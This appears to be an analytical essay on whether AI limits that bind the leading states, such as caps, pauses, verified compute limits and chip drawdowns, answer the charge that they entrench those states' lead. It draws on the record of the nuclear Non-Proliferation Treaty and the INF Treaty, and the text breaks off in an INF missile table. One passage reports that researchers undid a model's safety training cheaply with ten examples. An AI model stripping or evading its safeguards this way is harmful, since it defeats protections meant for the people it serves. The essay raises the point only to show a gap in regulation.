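# Limits that bind the leading AI states: can they answer the charge of entrenchment?

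## The charge of entrenchment and the idea of limits that bind the leaders

International limits on artificial intelligence (AI) are agreements by which states would restrict how powerful AI systems become, who may build them, or how much computing hardware anyone may use for them. A common proposal is a ban on very large training runs. In a training run, a company feeds data to a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Larger runs generally yield more capable models. Suppose that every member of the United Nations agreed to ban runs above a size that only a few companies, all in the United States and China, could reach. As a safety rule this looks modest, because only the few projects with the least predictable results would have to stop, while hospitals, universities and small firms would carry on as before. For some years, the ban would restrict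 only the leaders.

A minister in Islamabad or Nairobi may read the same text differently. The American and Chinese companies keep the models they trained before the ban took effect, along with their chips, engineers and customers, and continue to earn money from all of them. The minister's country can never build a model as good. Lawyers call this exemption for existing models grandfathering, and it means that a limit that stops the leaders today also protects their lead later.

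The entrenchment charge is the objection that safety limits on AI lock in the advantage of those already ahead. The leaders gained their position without such limits, the limits begin once they hold it, and they have the largest say in when the limits end. The charge does not depend on bad faith, because sincere fear of AI and a cynical wish to shut out competitors would lead to much the same treaty. An older phrase for the complaint is "kicking away the ladder". The German economist Friedrich List used the image in 1841 to describe Britain, which had grown rich behind tariffs and then recommended free trade to everyone else. The economist Ha-Joon Chang made it the title of a 2002 book on the policies that rich countries press on poor ones.

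Officials now make the charge explicitly about AI. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that it must stay under human control. Aguirre (2026) responded to these events in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. The next day Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports this line alongside the speeches of ten other governments. Dar argued that if a few set the pace of the frontier and hold others back through restrictions, existing divides will worsen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control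 over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

Dar took the calls for pacing seriously and did not reject restraint. In the Indian press, Mithun MK (2026) similarly urged India to back a temporary, verifiable pause in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, but added that it must not help American and Chinese companies preserve their lead.

*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, traces the suspicion to the 1950s, when the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology under American oversight and could withdraw it. The essay also cites a recent example. In 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly moved to bar foreign nationals from two frontier AI systems that universities and companies abroad were already using, then restored access at the end of June. For anyone who depends on such systems,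 that episode supports the suspicion better than any theory of hegemony does.

### Why limits usually fall on chips

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. That total is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times how long they work. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second will together reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. A hundred such chips would need more than three years. (Real runs take longer, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data.)

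A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule bans or supervises training. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and imposes extra duties on the developer. Guidelines from the European Commission treat a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The ban in the opening example would use the same kind of threshold to prohibit training rather than supervise it.

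Regulators could in principle limit data, algorithms or talent instead, but those are hard to count and easy to move. Chips are physical objects that sit in large buildings, draw a great deal of electricity and come from very few firms. They are also what other countries most plainly lack. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that without this hardware, no amount of staff training, regulatory reform or national strategy lets a country train its own large models. He cites 2025 figures showing that the United States and China have about nine-tenths of the world's AI cluster performance. This concentration makes chips convenient to regulate, but it also makes a rule about chips look like a rule made by their owners.

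Smugglers evade limits on chips. US prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least 160 million dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. Compute thresholds also miss some changes to models. Gomes cites researchers who undid a model's safety training with ten examples for under twenty cents, a change too small for any FLOP threshold to catch. Gomes concludes that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative deepens dependence and pushes use out of sight. The smuggling figures support the claim about hidden use better than the claim about dependence. Even so, a state that wants to make the most capable models still needs a great many chips for a long time.

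### Four forms of restraint

One reply to the charge is that the leaders should bind themselves first, or most. The leading states are those whose companies or agencies can train the most capable models, at present the United States and, some months behind, China. All other states are lagging states, and so is China compared with the United States. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. Leader-binding restraint is a narrower idea, a limit that requires the leading states to stop, cut or give up something they would otherwise do or keep. It can take four forms.

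A cap is an upper limit on an activity or a stock. For example, the United States and China might agree that no company in either country will train a model using more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

In a pause, developers stop making more capable models for a fixed time or until they meet a condition. Under MK's proposal for India, for example, governments would agree on capability levels that trigger a temporary stop.

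A verified compute limit is a limit on chips, or on their use, that outsiders can check. Inspectors from other states might count the chips in every large data centre and examine records of how they were used.

A drawdown is a reduction of what a state already holds. For example, the United States might destroy one in ten of its AI chips while foreign inspectors watched.

Caps and pauses limit only what the leaders do next. The complaint is about what they have already accumulated, and only a drawdown reduces that. A drawdown is also the hardest of the three to undo, because a company can quickly end a pause but cannot rebuild a destroyed chip.

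### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When a government says its offer of restraint answers the charge of entrenchment, it may mean that the leaders give up something real, that the gap does not widen, or that the gap narrows. Speakers tend to slide from the first claim to the third. The three claims are easier to tell apart in a hypothetical case where a leading state has 100,000 AI chips, a lagging state has 10,000, and both would double their stock within a year without an agreement.

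| What the two states do for a year | Leading state's chips | Lagging state's chips | Ratio | What the leader gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 200,000 | 20,000 | 10 to 1 | Nothing |
| Both freeze their stocks | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 to 1 | A year's growth |
| Both scrap a fifth and then freeze | 80,000 | 8,000 | 10 to 1 | A year's growth and 20,000 chips |
| Only the leader freezes | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5 to 1 | A year's growth |
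| The leader halts large training runs, keeps buying chips and blocks sales to the other | 200,000 | 10,000 | 20 to 1 | A year of new models |

In the third row, the leader destroys chips worth a great deal of money, and anyone may watch. The first two claims are true, but the third is false, because the lagging state is as far behind in proportion as it was before. The leader's diplomats could reply that the difference has shrunk from 90,000 chips to 72,000, but the ratio is the better guide to who can build what, because a state with a tenth of the chips needs ten times as long for the same training run.

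In the last row, the leader makes a real sacrifice and the gap in chips doubles. Chinese critics saw something close to this in a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei argued that the industry should slow itself down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Slowing down and denying chips to a rival are separate policies, but a lagging state will judge them by their combined effect.

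Opponents of treaties in the United States have the opposite worry. Before the latest round of proposals, McBride and Thierer (2025) warned in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that if the United States accepted limits, other nations would use them to catch up or race ahead. They think the third claim is likely to be true and treat it as a reason to refuse limits. Both camps can be right because they have different measures in mind. McBride and Thierer are worried by the fourth row and Beijing by the fifth. But the better a limit answers the entrenchment charge, the harder it will be to win support for it in the leading state. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that Washington would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

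### China and the states without a frontier developer

"Lagging" covers two quite different positions. China is close behind the United States, has its own developers, wants parity and objects to being held in second place. An editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put the point more usefully by asking, if Washington wants cooperation on safety while it restricts China's access to advanced chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

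Most other states have no company near the frontier and little prospect of one. They want access to the technology and a say in the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados told the General Assembly that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", in a speech quoted in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The policy institute Chatham House finds that many countries of the Global South put access to infrastructure, data and computing ahead of writing their own rules, and that anxiety over access has made middle powers less willing to support strict governance.

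These governments disagree with one another. Nigeria's vice president dismissed a policy built on fear as "paranoia", while Türkiye's president asked for a UN convention. India insists on each nation's right to develop its own models, and France intends to take part in the frontier race, so their aims are closer to China's.

The distinction matters because a measure can satisfy one group and do nothing for the other. If the United States and China agreed on equal caps, China would gain parity, but Barbados would face two fully entrenched powers, where China had been only partly entrenched before. Free access to American models would help Barbados a lot but would not interest Beijing. China is also on both sides of the charge. It speaks for the Global South, and Pakistan is a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched, yet MK's warning about companies preserving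 their lead named Chinese firms alongside American ones.

### Six questions for any limit

Whether limits that bind the leaders answer the charge of entrenchment depends on details that the word "restraint" leaves out. Six questions cover those details, and all six apply to every case: the disarmament pledges of the nuclear powers, the INF Treaty of 1987 (which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles), the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 (which limited battleships), the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 (which set emission targets for rich countries), the published drafts of AI treaties, and the offers of restraint that companies and governments made in 2026.

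1. Whom does the limit bind? A rule may cover every state on paper and in practice stop only the leaders, or only those who arrive later. The opening example does the first for some years and then the second.
2. From what baseline does it count? Equal percentage cuts from unequal holdings preserve the ratio, and an allowance based on past holdings rewards whoever moved first.
3. By what date must the leaders act? Nobody can show that a state has broken a promise with no deadline, a difficulty that has followed the nuclear powers' pledge to disarm.
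4. Who can check? If only the leaders' own agencies can, everyone else has to take compliance on trust. Chatham House doubts that China could accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, so a scheme that depends on such access may never start.
5. What follows a default? A credible commitment is a promise that others expect a state to keep because breaking it would be costly, visible or impossible. A leader that can withdraw at no cost, with its chips and staff intact, has promised very little.
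6. What do the others get? A leader's sacrifice does not by itself give a state without a developer any computing power, any models or any vote. Such a state may reasonably ask why it should sign away a future option in exchange for watching someone else give up a present one.

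## The disarmament pledges of the nuclear weapon states, 1970 to 2026

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the longest-running test of the bargain that AI limits would repeat. Most of the world's states agreed never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the few that already had them agreed to work towards giving them up. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties.

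States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or receive them, and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their civilian nuclear material stays civilian. In exchange, they may develop nuclear power, with technical help. States with nuclear weapons promise not to hand them to anyone else and, under Article VI, to negotiate on disarmament.

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, the Soviet Union (later succeeded by Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China, which had first tested only in October 1964. Any other country with a bomb can join only by giving it up, as South Africa did in 1991. India, which first tested in 1974, never joined, and neither did Pakistan or Israel. North Korea announced its withdrawal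 in 2003. This grandfathering has no expiry date, and Indian officials have complained of "nuclear apartheid" for decades.

### What Article VI obliges

Article VI requires each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would disband conventional armies as well. It does not specify a number of warheads or provide for inspectors. The words "at an early date" apply to the arms race, so disarmament has no deadline.

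This wording has led to disputes over whether a state can keep its promise by negotiating or must reach a result, and whether nuclear disarmament must wait for general disarmament, which would delay it almost indefinitely. Defenders of the nuclear weapon states have also pointed out that Article VI binds every party, so Barbados owes good-faith negotiations as much as the United States does.

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. In the court's advisory opinion of 8 July 1996, the judges split on that question but agreed unanimously that Article VI requires states to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. That favours the non-nuclear states' reading, but advisory opinions are not binding, and the judges set no date. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where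 the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, sued the nuclear-armed states over their failure to negotiate. The court dismissed the three cases that went forward, against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. No international court has ruled on whether the five nuclear weapon states are in breach of Article VI.

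The strength of the link between the two sets of promises is also open to argument. In the United Nations' *Final Document* (2010), the review of the treaty describes the other states' renunciation of nuclear weapons as made in the context of "corresponding legally binding commitments" to disarm. That would make the treaty a two-sided contract. But a footnote assigns responsibility for the review to the conference president alone, because the delegates had not agreed on it.

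### What the other states gave up in 1995

The treaty's drafters gave it a first term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Fixed periods would have given the non-nuclear states repeated leverage, because at each renewal they could have made their consent depend on what the five nuclear weapon states had done toward disarmament since the last one.

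In May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote, and the non-nuclear states received three things in return. The five nuclear weapon states agreed to principles and objectives for disarmament, which included finishing by 1996 a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, immediately starting talks on a ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that bombs need), and "systematic and progressive" efforts to cut arsenals. All parties agreed to more thorough reviews every five years. Arab governments obtained a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

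The only pledge with a deadline was the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which negotiators finished in time for states to sign in September 1996. Thirty years later, diplomats were still discussing how to begin on the others.

A non-nuclear state can still leave the NPT on three months' notice, but leaving alone makes it look like a would-be proliferator and invites sanctions or worse. States could vote together on renewal without that stigma, but the 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely ended such votes.

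### The promises of 2000 and 2010

At the 2000 review conference the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps, reproduced in full in the Acronym Institute's *NPT Review Conference 2000, Final Document (excerpts)* (2000). The sixth step was an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear weapon states to eliminate their arsenals completely. Delegates put general and complete disarmament in a separate step, the eleventh, as an ultimate objective, which made it harder to argue that nuclear disarmament had to wait for it.

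Ten years later the parties adopted a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *2010 Review Conference* (2010) sets out the plan in full. Many of the 22 only "encourage" states to do something. Others are specific enough for an outsider to check whether governments carried them out.

| Promise | When made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a test ban treaty by 1996 | 1995 | Done in September 1996 |
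| Bring the test ban into force | 2000, 2010 | Not in force; the United States, China and Russia are among nine states whose ratification it still needs |
| No test explosions in the meantime | 2000, 2010 | The five have announced none since 1996; Washington accuses China of one in 2020 and has threatened to resume its own |
| Negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons | 1995, 2000 (within five years), 2010 (at once) | No treaty and no sustained negotiations |
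| Bring START II into force and conclude START III | 2000 | Neither happened |
| Preserve the ABM Treaty | 2000 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Bring New START into force | 2010 | In force from 2011, expired in February 2026 |
| Discuss deeper cuts after New START | 2010 | No successor |

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited Soviet and American defences against ballistic missiles, on the theory that a country with weak defences gives its rival less reason to build more missiles. At the 2000 conference the United States joined in calling the treaty a "cornerstone of strategic stability". Nineteen months later President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty allowed. The day after the withdrawal took effect, in June 2002, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The United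 States broke no treaty by leaving, but its promise to the other NPT parties two years earlier had no visible effect on the decision.

The test ban has a different weakness. It can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it, so any one of them can block it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and China has waited for the United States to ratify it first. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, leaving the five further from keeping this promise than they were in 2010.

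Blame for the lack of a fissile material treaty is less one-sided. The treaty would be negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, and Pakistan has refused to let talks start. Pakistan says a ban on future production would permanently leave India with a larger stock of material. Its foreign minister made the same complaint about AI in September 2026, but in nuclear diplomacy Pakistan has made it for years and has had a veto to back it.

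### How two monitors judged the 2010 plan

*The NPT Action Plan* (Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson, 2015) is a March 2015 report by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. It graded all 64 actions red, yellow or green for the period from May 2010 to February 2015, using public documents and the few answers governments sent. Red meant no concrete progress, yellow meant some effort but not enough, and green meant that states were making progress and carrying out the action, though they need not have finished.

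| Part of the plan | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament (22 actions) | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Non-proliferation (23 actions by the authors' count) | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Peaceful nuclear energy (18 actions) | 1 | 6 | 11 |

(The non-proliferation lights add up to 24, which is also the number of actions from 23 to 46, so the stated total of 23 looks like a slip.)

On these figures, governments were moving forward on fewer than a quarter of the disarmament actions, compared with half of those on non-proliferation. The figures partly support the conclusion that the nuclear weapon states defaulted while everyone else complied, but the grades should not be taken entirely at face value.

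The graders, Gandenberger and colleagues, campaign for disarmament, and their publication ends by urging governments to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Under Action 3 the five nuclear weapon states were to cut their arsenals further. The world total did fall, but the graders did not count the action as implemented because most of the scrapped warheads had already been in storage or out of service. They also thought modernisation programmes undid much of the value of the cuts. A more lenient grader could have given a better mark on the same facts.

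The comparison between the parts of the plan is weaker still. Gandenberger and colleagues concede that the non-proliferation actions are neither very strong nor very concrete and mostly call on states to "stay the course", which makes a green light easy to get. At least three of the unmet disarmament actions depended on the Conference on Disarmament, where a state outside the NPT had blocked the latest proposals.

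The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, tracked the same 22 disarmament actions by another method. Mukhatzhanova (2013), in *Implementation of the Conclusions and Recommendations for Follow-on Actions*, broke each action into yes-or-no questions, such as whether states had reported their surplus fissile material to the IAEA. She chose not to award scores. She put steps taken before 2010 in a separate category so that states could not claim credit for them twice, and marked contentious developments such as modernisation with a red flag.

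She was just as critical of the five. She judged overall progress since 2010 "very limited" and thought it had slowed after the spring of 2012. New START was the clearest success, and the United Kingdom had announced a cut to no more than 180 warheads. But governments had begun or planned most of the measures before they adopted the plan, and they mostly did not change their policies where an action required it. So the 2010 plan seems largely to have recorded restraint that would have happened anyway. The Swiss government sponsored both monitors, but their methods and institutional aims differ enough that their agreement still adds some support to the findings.

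Mukhatzhanova also explains why the parts of the plan are so uneven. Only the disarmament part began as an action plan. France and Russia, among others, then insisted on balance, and negotiators rewrote looser texts on non-proliferation and nuclear energy to match. Even the disarmament part had almost no targets or deadlines. The firmest date was 2014, when the five nuclear weapon states were to report on Action 5, which asked them to speed up progress on matters ranging from overall stockpiles to the risk of accidental use. After several rounds of confidential meetings, they had set up a working group on terminology. By 2015, according to Gandenberger and colleagues, their discussions had centred on an unrequested glossary of nuclear terms.

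### Three failed conferences and the end of New START

The parties have not agreed on a substantive review of the treaty since 2010. In 2015 and 2022 they adopted only procedural reports, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, and in 2026 they again failed to agree. Disarmament was not the immediate cause of any of these failures.

In 2015 the United States blocked the final text over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The conference was meant to help fulfil a promise made in return for the 1995 extension. The parties had agreed in 2010 to hold it in 2012, but the organisers postponed it without setting a new date. Egypt's delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting in 2013, objecting that it could not go on agreeing to "outcomes that do not get implemented". In 2022 Russia refused to accept references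 to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its troops occupied.

The 2026 NPT review conference ran for four weeks in New York and ended on 22 May. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the delegates.

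By then the five had removed most of the substance from the disarmament section. The United States, Russia and China quarrelled in public throughout the conference but worked together on this. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that they forced out every passage committing them to begin "negotiations on disarmament", or even to hold discussions on an "urgent" basis. The last draft called only for "constructive dialogue", which might "facilitate future arms control discussions". The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points out that this is weaker than Article VI, which has bound all five for decades.

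The Arms Control Association, where Kimball is executive director, lobbies for disarmament. But Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives the same account and adds that the five also removed mild requests for more transparency on their part. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or grew weaker between the first draft and the last, without attributing each change to a government. The list includes:

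- the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons
- criticism of states that modernise and expand their arsenals
- no first use of nuclear weapons
- a successor to New START
- a moratorium on producing fissile material
- human control over nuclear weapons

The states that in 1995 gave up their vote on renewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty have feared ever since that they made the privilege of the five nuclear weapon states permanent. The first draft at the 2026 review conference included a statement that they had not, but they could not keep it in the text. This loss matters most to the question of entrenchment. They did save the passage supporting the test ban, against American resistance.

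At the conference, the United States proposed talks among all five nuclear weapon states. China's representative, Sun Xiaobo, replied that China had no interest and that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others. China still has far fewer warheads than either Russia or the United States, so it has some grounds for saying that they should reduce their arsenals first. But it is also expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, and American advocates of new weapons cite this build-up as their reason.

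New START, the one promise of 2010 that the United States and Russia had clearly kept, expired in February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Russia had already suspended its part in the treaty and stopped supplying data, although the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* records that both governments said they would keep to the limits until 2026. Russia offered to keep to them for one more year, but the United States did not take up the offer. The two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. In December 2026 the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) was still calling on the two countries to resume talks.

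### The case for the five: four-fifths of the warheads are gone

If a state can meet its Article VI obligation in steps, defenders of the five nuclear weapon states can point to very large cuts. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, made nearly all of the cuts.

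The recent figures are less encouraging. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the standard annual estimates. Its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that 9,745 of the world's 12,187 warheads are in military stockpiles, available for use, and that the rest are retired and awaiting dismantlement. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, calculate that the usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year. The overall total, which includes retired warheads until they are dismantled, fell only because the United States and Russia are still dismantling theirs, and they are doing so more slowly.

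| Country, 2026 | Usable stockpile | Retired, not yet dismantled |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,020 |
| United States | about 3,700 | about 1,300 |
| China | about 620 | – |

The Russian figures come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the American ones from SIPRI estimates reported in The Washington Times (2026), and the Chinese one directly from SIPRI. France has ordered an increase in its arsenal, the United Kingdom has raised its ceiling, and both have stopped publishing the size of their stockpiles. There was never much verification of the five states' promises, and outsiders now have less information with which to check them.

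This drawdown only partly answers a charge of entrenchment. It greatly narrowed the gap among the nuclear weapon states. In the mid-1980s the United States had more than 20,000 warheads and China a couple of hundred, a ratio of about a hundred to one. The ratio is now six to one. But the cuts did not change the number of warheads permitted to states such as Egypt or Brazil, which remained zero. A leading state can give up most of what it holds, as the United States did, without changing which states are allowed to hold it.

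The NPT also probably did not cause much of the drawdown. The big cuts came with the end of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow made them through agreements with each other, such as the INF Treaty of 1987, and through parallel decisions. Both wanted fewer weapons and could check on each other. The non-nuclear states welcomed the cuts, but there is little sign that their complaints produced them.

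### Did broken promises weaken the others' compliance?

Many diplomats assume that the nuclear weapon states' failure to keep their disarmament pledges has weakened non-proliferation, or will. After the 2026 NPT review conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that non-proliferation and disarmament were "two sides of the same coin", and that the five nuclear weapon states were wrong to expect one without the other. If that is true, leading AI states that want lagging states to respect limits on AI have a selfish reason to bind themselves.

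The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined the idea, which he calls the linkage hypothesis, in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (*International Security*, 2012). He observed that both sides treated their answer as self-evident. He collected every argument he could find for and against, and sorted them into five groups: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. He compared the reasoning on each side but did not measure the size of any effect.

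Knopf separates a direct link from an indirect one. Under a direct link, a country builds a bomb because of what the nuclear weapon states do. India's elites, for example, have cited China's arsenal. Under an indirect link, countries that do not want a bomb grow resentful and stop helping to enforce the rules against those that do. He finds the indirect link more widely plausible, mainly because people care about fairness and react strongly when a partner breaks a bargain, even at some cost to themselves. The nuclear weapon states were asking for stricter inspections and limits on fuel production when they had not fulfilled their own side of the deal.

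In the Belfer Center policy brief *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, drawn from the article, Knopf argues that non-nuclear states pay less attention to the number of warheads than to signs of whether the owners mean to keep them for ever. American ratification of the test ban would therefore impress them more than another round of cuts. He expects the benefit of a renewed commitment to disarmament to be "modest", because so many other things influence what states do.

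Matthew Kroenig, of Georgetown University, doubts that the American nuclear posture has even a modest effect on the spread of weapons. In *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (2016), he argues that security, economic and political factors drive other states' decisions, and that these leave "little if any remaining variance" for the American posture to explain. Two years earlier, introducing a special issue on the subject, Gartzke and Kroenig had written that nuclear postures could have an important independent effect on proliferation, often in unexpected ways. They cited evidence that a nuclear ally's guarantee reduces a country's incentive to build its own bomb. This is evidence against simple versions of the linkage hypothesis, since a nuclear state that disarms may make the allies it protects nervous.

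Kroenig and Knopf are partly addressing different questions. Hardly any country decides whether to build a bomb by checking progress on the thirteen steps. That progress might still affect whether a country's diplomats accept a new inspection rule or vote to punish a third country, and the record partly supports both sides on this question.

Throughout this period, most non-nuclear states kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Scheinman (2021), a former American envoy on non-proliferation, notes that there were about as many nuclear-armed states as thirty years before, although forecasters in the 1960s had expected 20 to 25. By 2010, 102 states were also applying the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access and which the NPT does not require. Some states refused. Brazil ruled out further restrictions in its 2008 national defence strategy until the nuclear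 weapon states made progress on disarmament.

Relations among the great powers explain the outcomes of the review conferences better than warhead counts do. In 1985, when arsenals were close to their peak, the United States and the Soviet Union set their differences aside and the conference reached consensus. Since 2015 the parties have failed to reach consensus three times, with less than a quarter as many warheads in the world.

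My own reading of this evidence would be too strong if it credited restraint with the others' good behaviour.

 

Most countries had their own reasons not to build nuclear weapons, such as the expense or the protection of an ally, and would probably have gone without them whatever the five nuclear weapon states did. Wide compliance with the NPT has survived half a century of weak restraint by those five. That patience may not carry over to AI, because giving up nuclear weapons cost most countries no income, while giving up advanced AI might cost them a great deal.

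### The ban treaty of 2017

The non-nuclear states responded to the broken promises mainly with a treaty of their own. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear weapons do to people, and 155 governments endorsed a joint statement on the subject. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for states that join. It took effect in 2021.

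No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Its parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and rejected nuclear deterrence as a "fallacy", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a Jiji Press report. They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off the trust fund that would pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The Arms Control Association, which sympathises with the treaty, told the delegates that the treaty had not put "adequate pressure" on the nuclear weapon states.

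The states without nuclear weapons responded by writing a stricter rule, under which they renounced the weapons a second time, and hoped that shame would push the five nuclear weapon states to disarm. They did not retaliate by building bombs or leaving the NPT together. The strategy is respectable for countries with no other leverage, but so far the five have been able to ignore it.

### The six questions

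The NPT contains two promises, and the six questions give very different answers for each.

| Question | Promise not to acquire nuclear weapons | Promise to disarm |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Every party that had not tested by 1967 | All parties on paper; only five have anything to give up |
| From what baseline? | Zero | None |
| By what date? | On joining, with an inspection agreement in force within 18 months of the start of talks | None |
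| Who can check? | IAEA inspectors | No international body; the United States and Russia checked each other under New START |
| What follows a default? | Referral to the Security Council, possibly sanctions | Critical speeches and a failed conference |
| What do the others get? | The five face few new rivals, at once | Fewer warheads in the world, and no say over those that remain |

The problem in the fifth row is worse than it looks because the five nuclear weapon states are also the permanent members of the Security Council, each with a veto. They can judge other states' failures to comply and block any Council action over their own.

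New START included numerical limits, a deadline for meeting them and on-site inspections, all of which Article VI lacks. The United States and Russia both met the limits on time, in 2018. But they had made those promises to each other, and each could have punished the other by building more weapons. Egypt and Brazil could threaten nothing comparable. The treaty's non-nuclear members did have a vote in 1995 on how long to extend it, but they gave up that leverage by agreeing to extend it indefinitely. A lagging state that negotiates over AI could ask for a treaty that lapses unless its members choose to renew it.

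## The INF Treaty and the verified destruction of missiles and AI chips

On 8 December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers, and never to build such missiles again. Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft stayed legal. In the preamble the two governments cited their duty to disarm under Article VI of the NPT, so they evidently wanted other countries to see the treaty as partly fulfilling that duty.

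The INF Treaty is the closest precedent for a drawdown of AI chips. Two leading states destroyed working missiles on a fixed schedule while each other's inspectors watched, and the state that had more destroyed more.

### What each side destroyed

By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The counts by type in the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) add up to those totals.

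| Missile | Owner | Destroyed | Condition when the treaty was signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGM-109G cruise missile | United States | 443 | Arriving in Western Europe since 1983 |
| Pershing II | United States | 234 | Arriving in West Germany since 1983 |
| Pershing IA | United States | 169 | None deployed |
| SS-12 | Soviet Union | 718 | About 30 per cent deployed |
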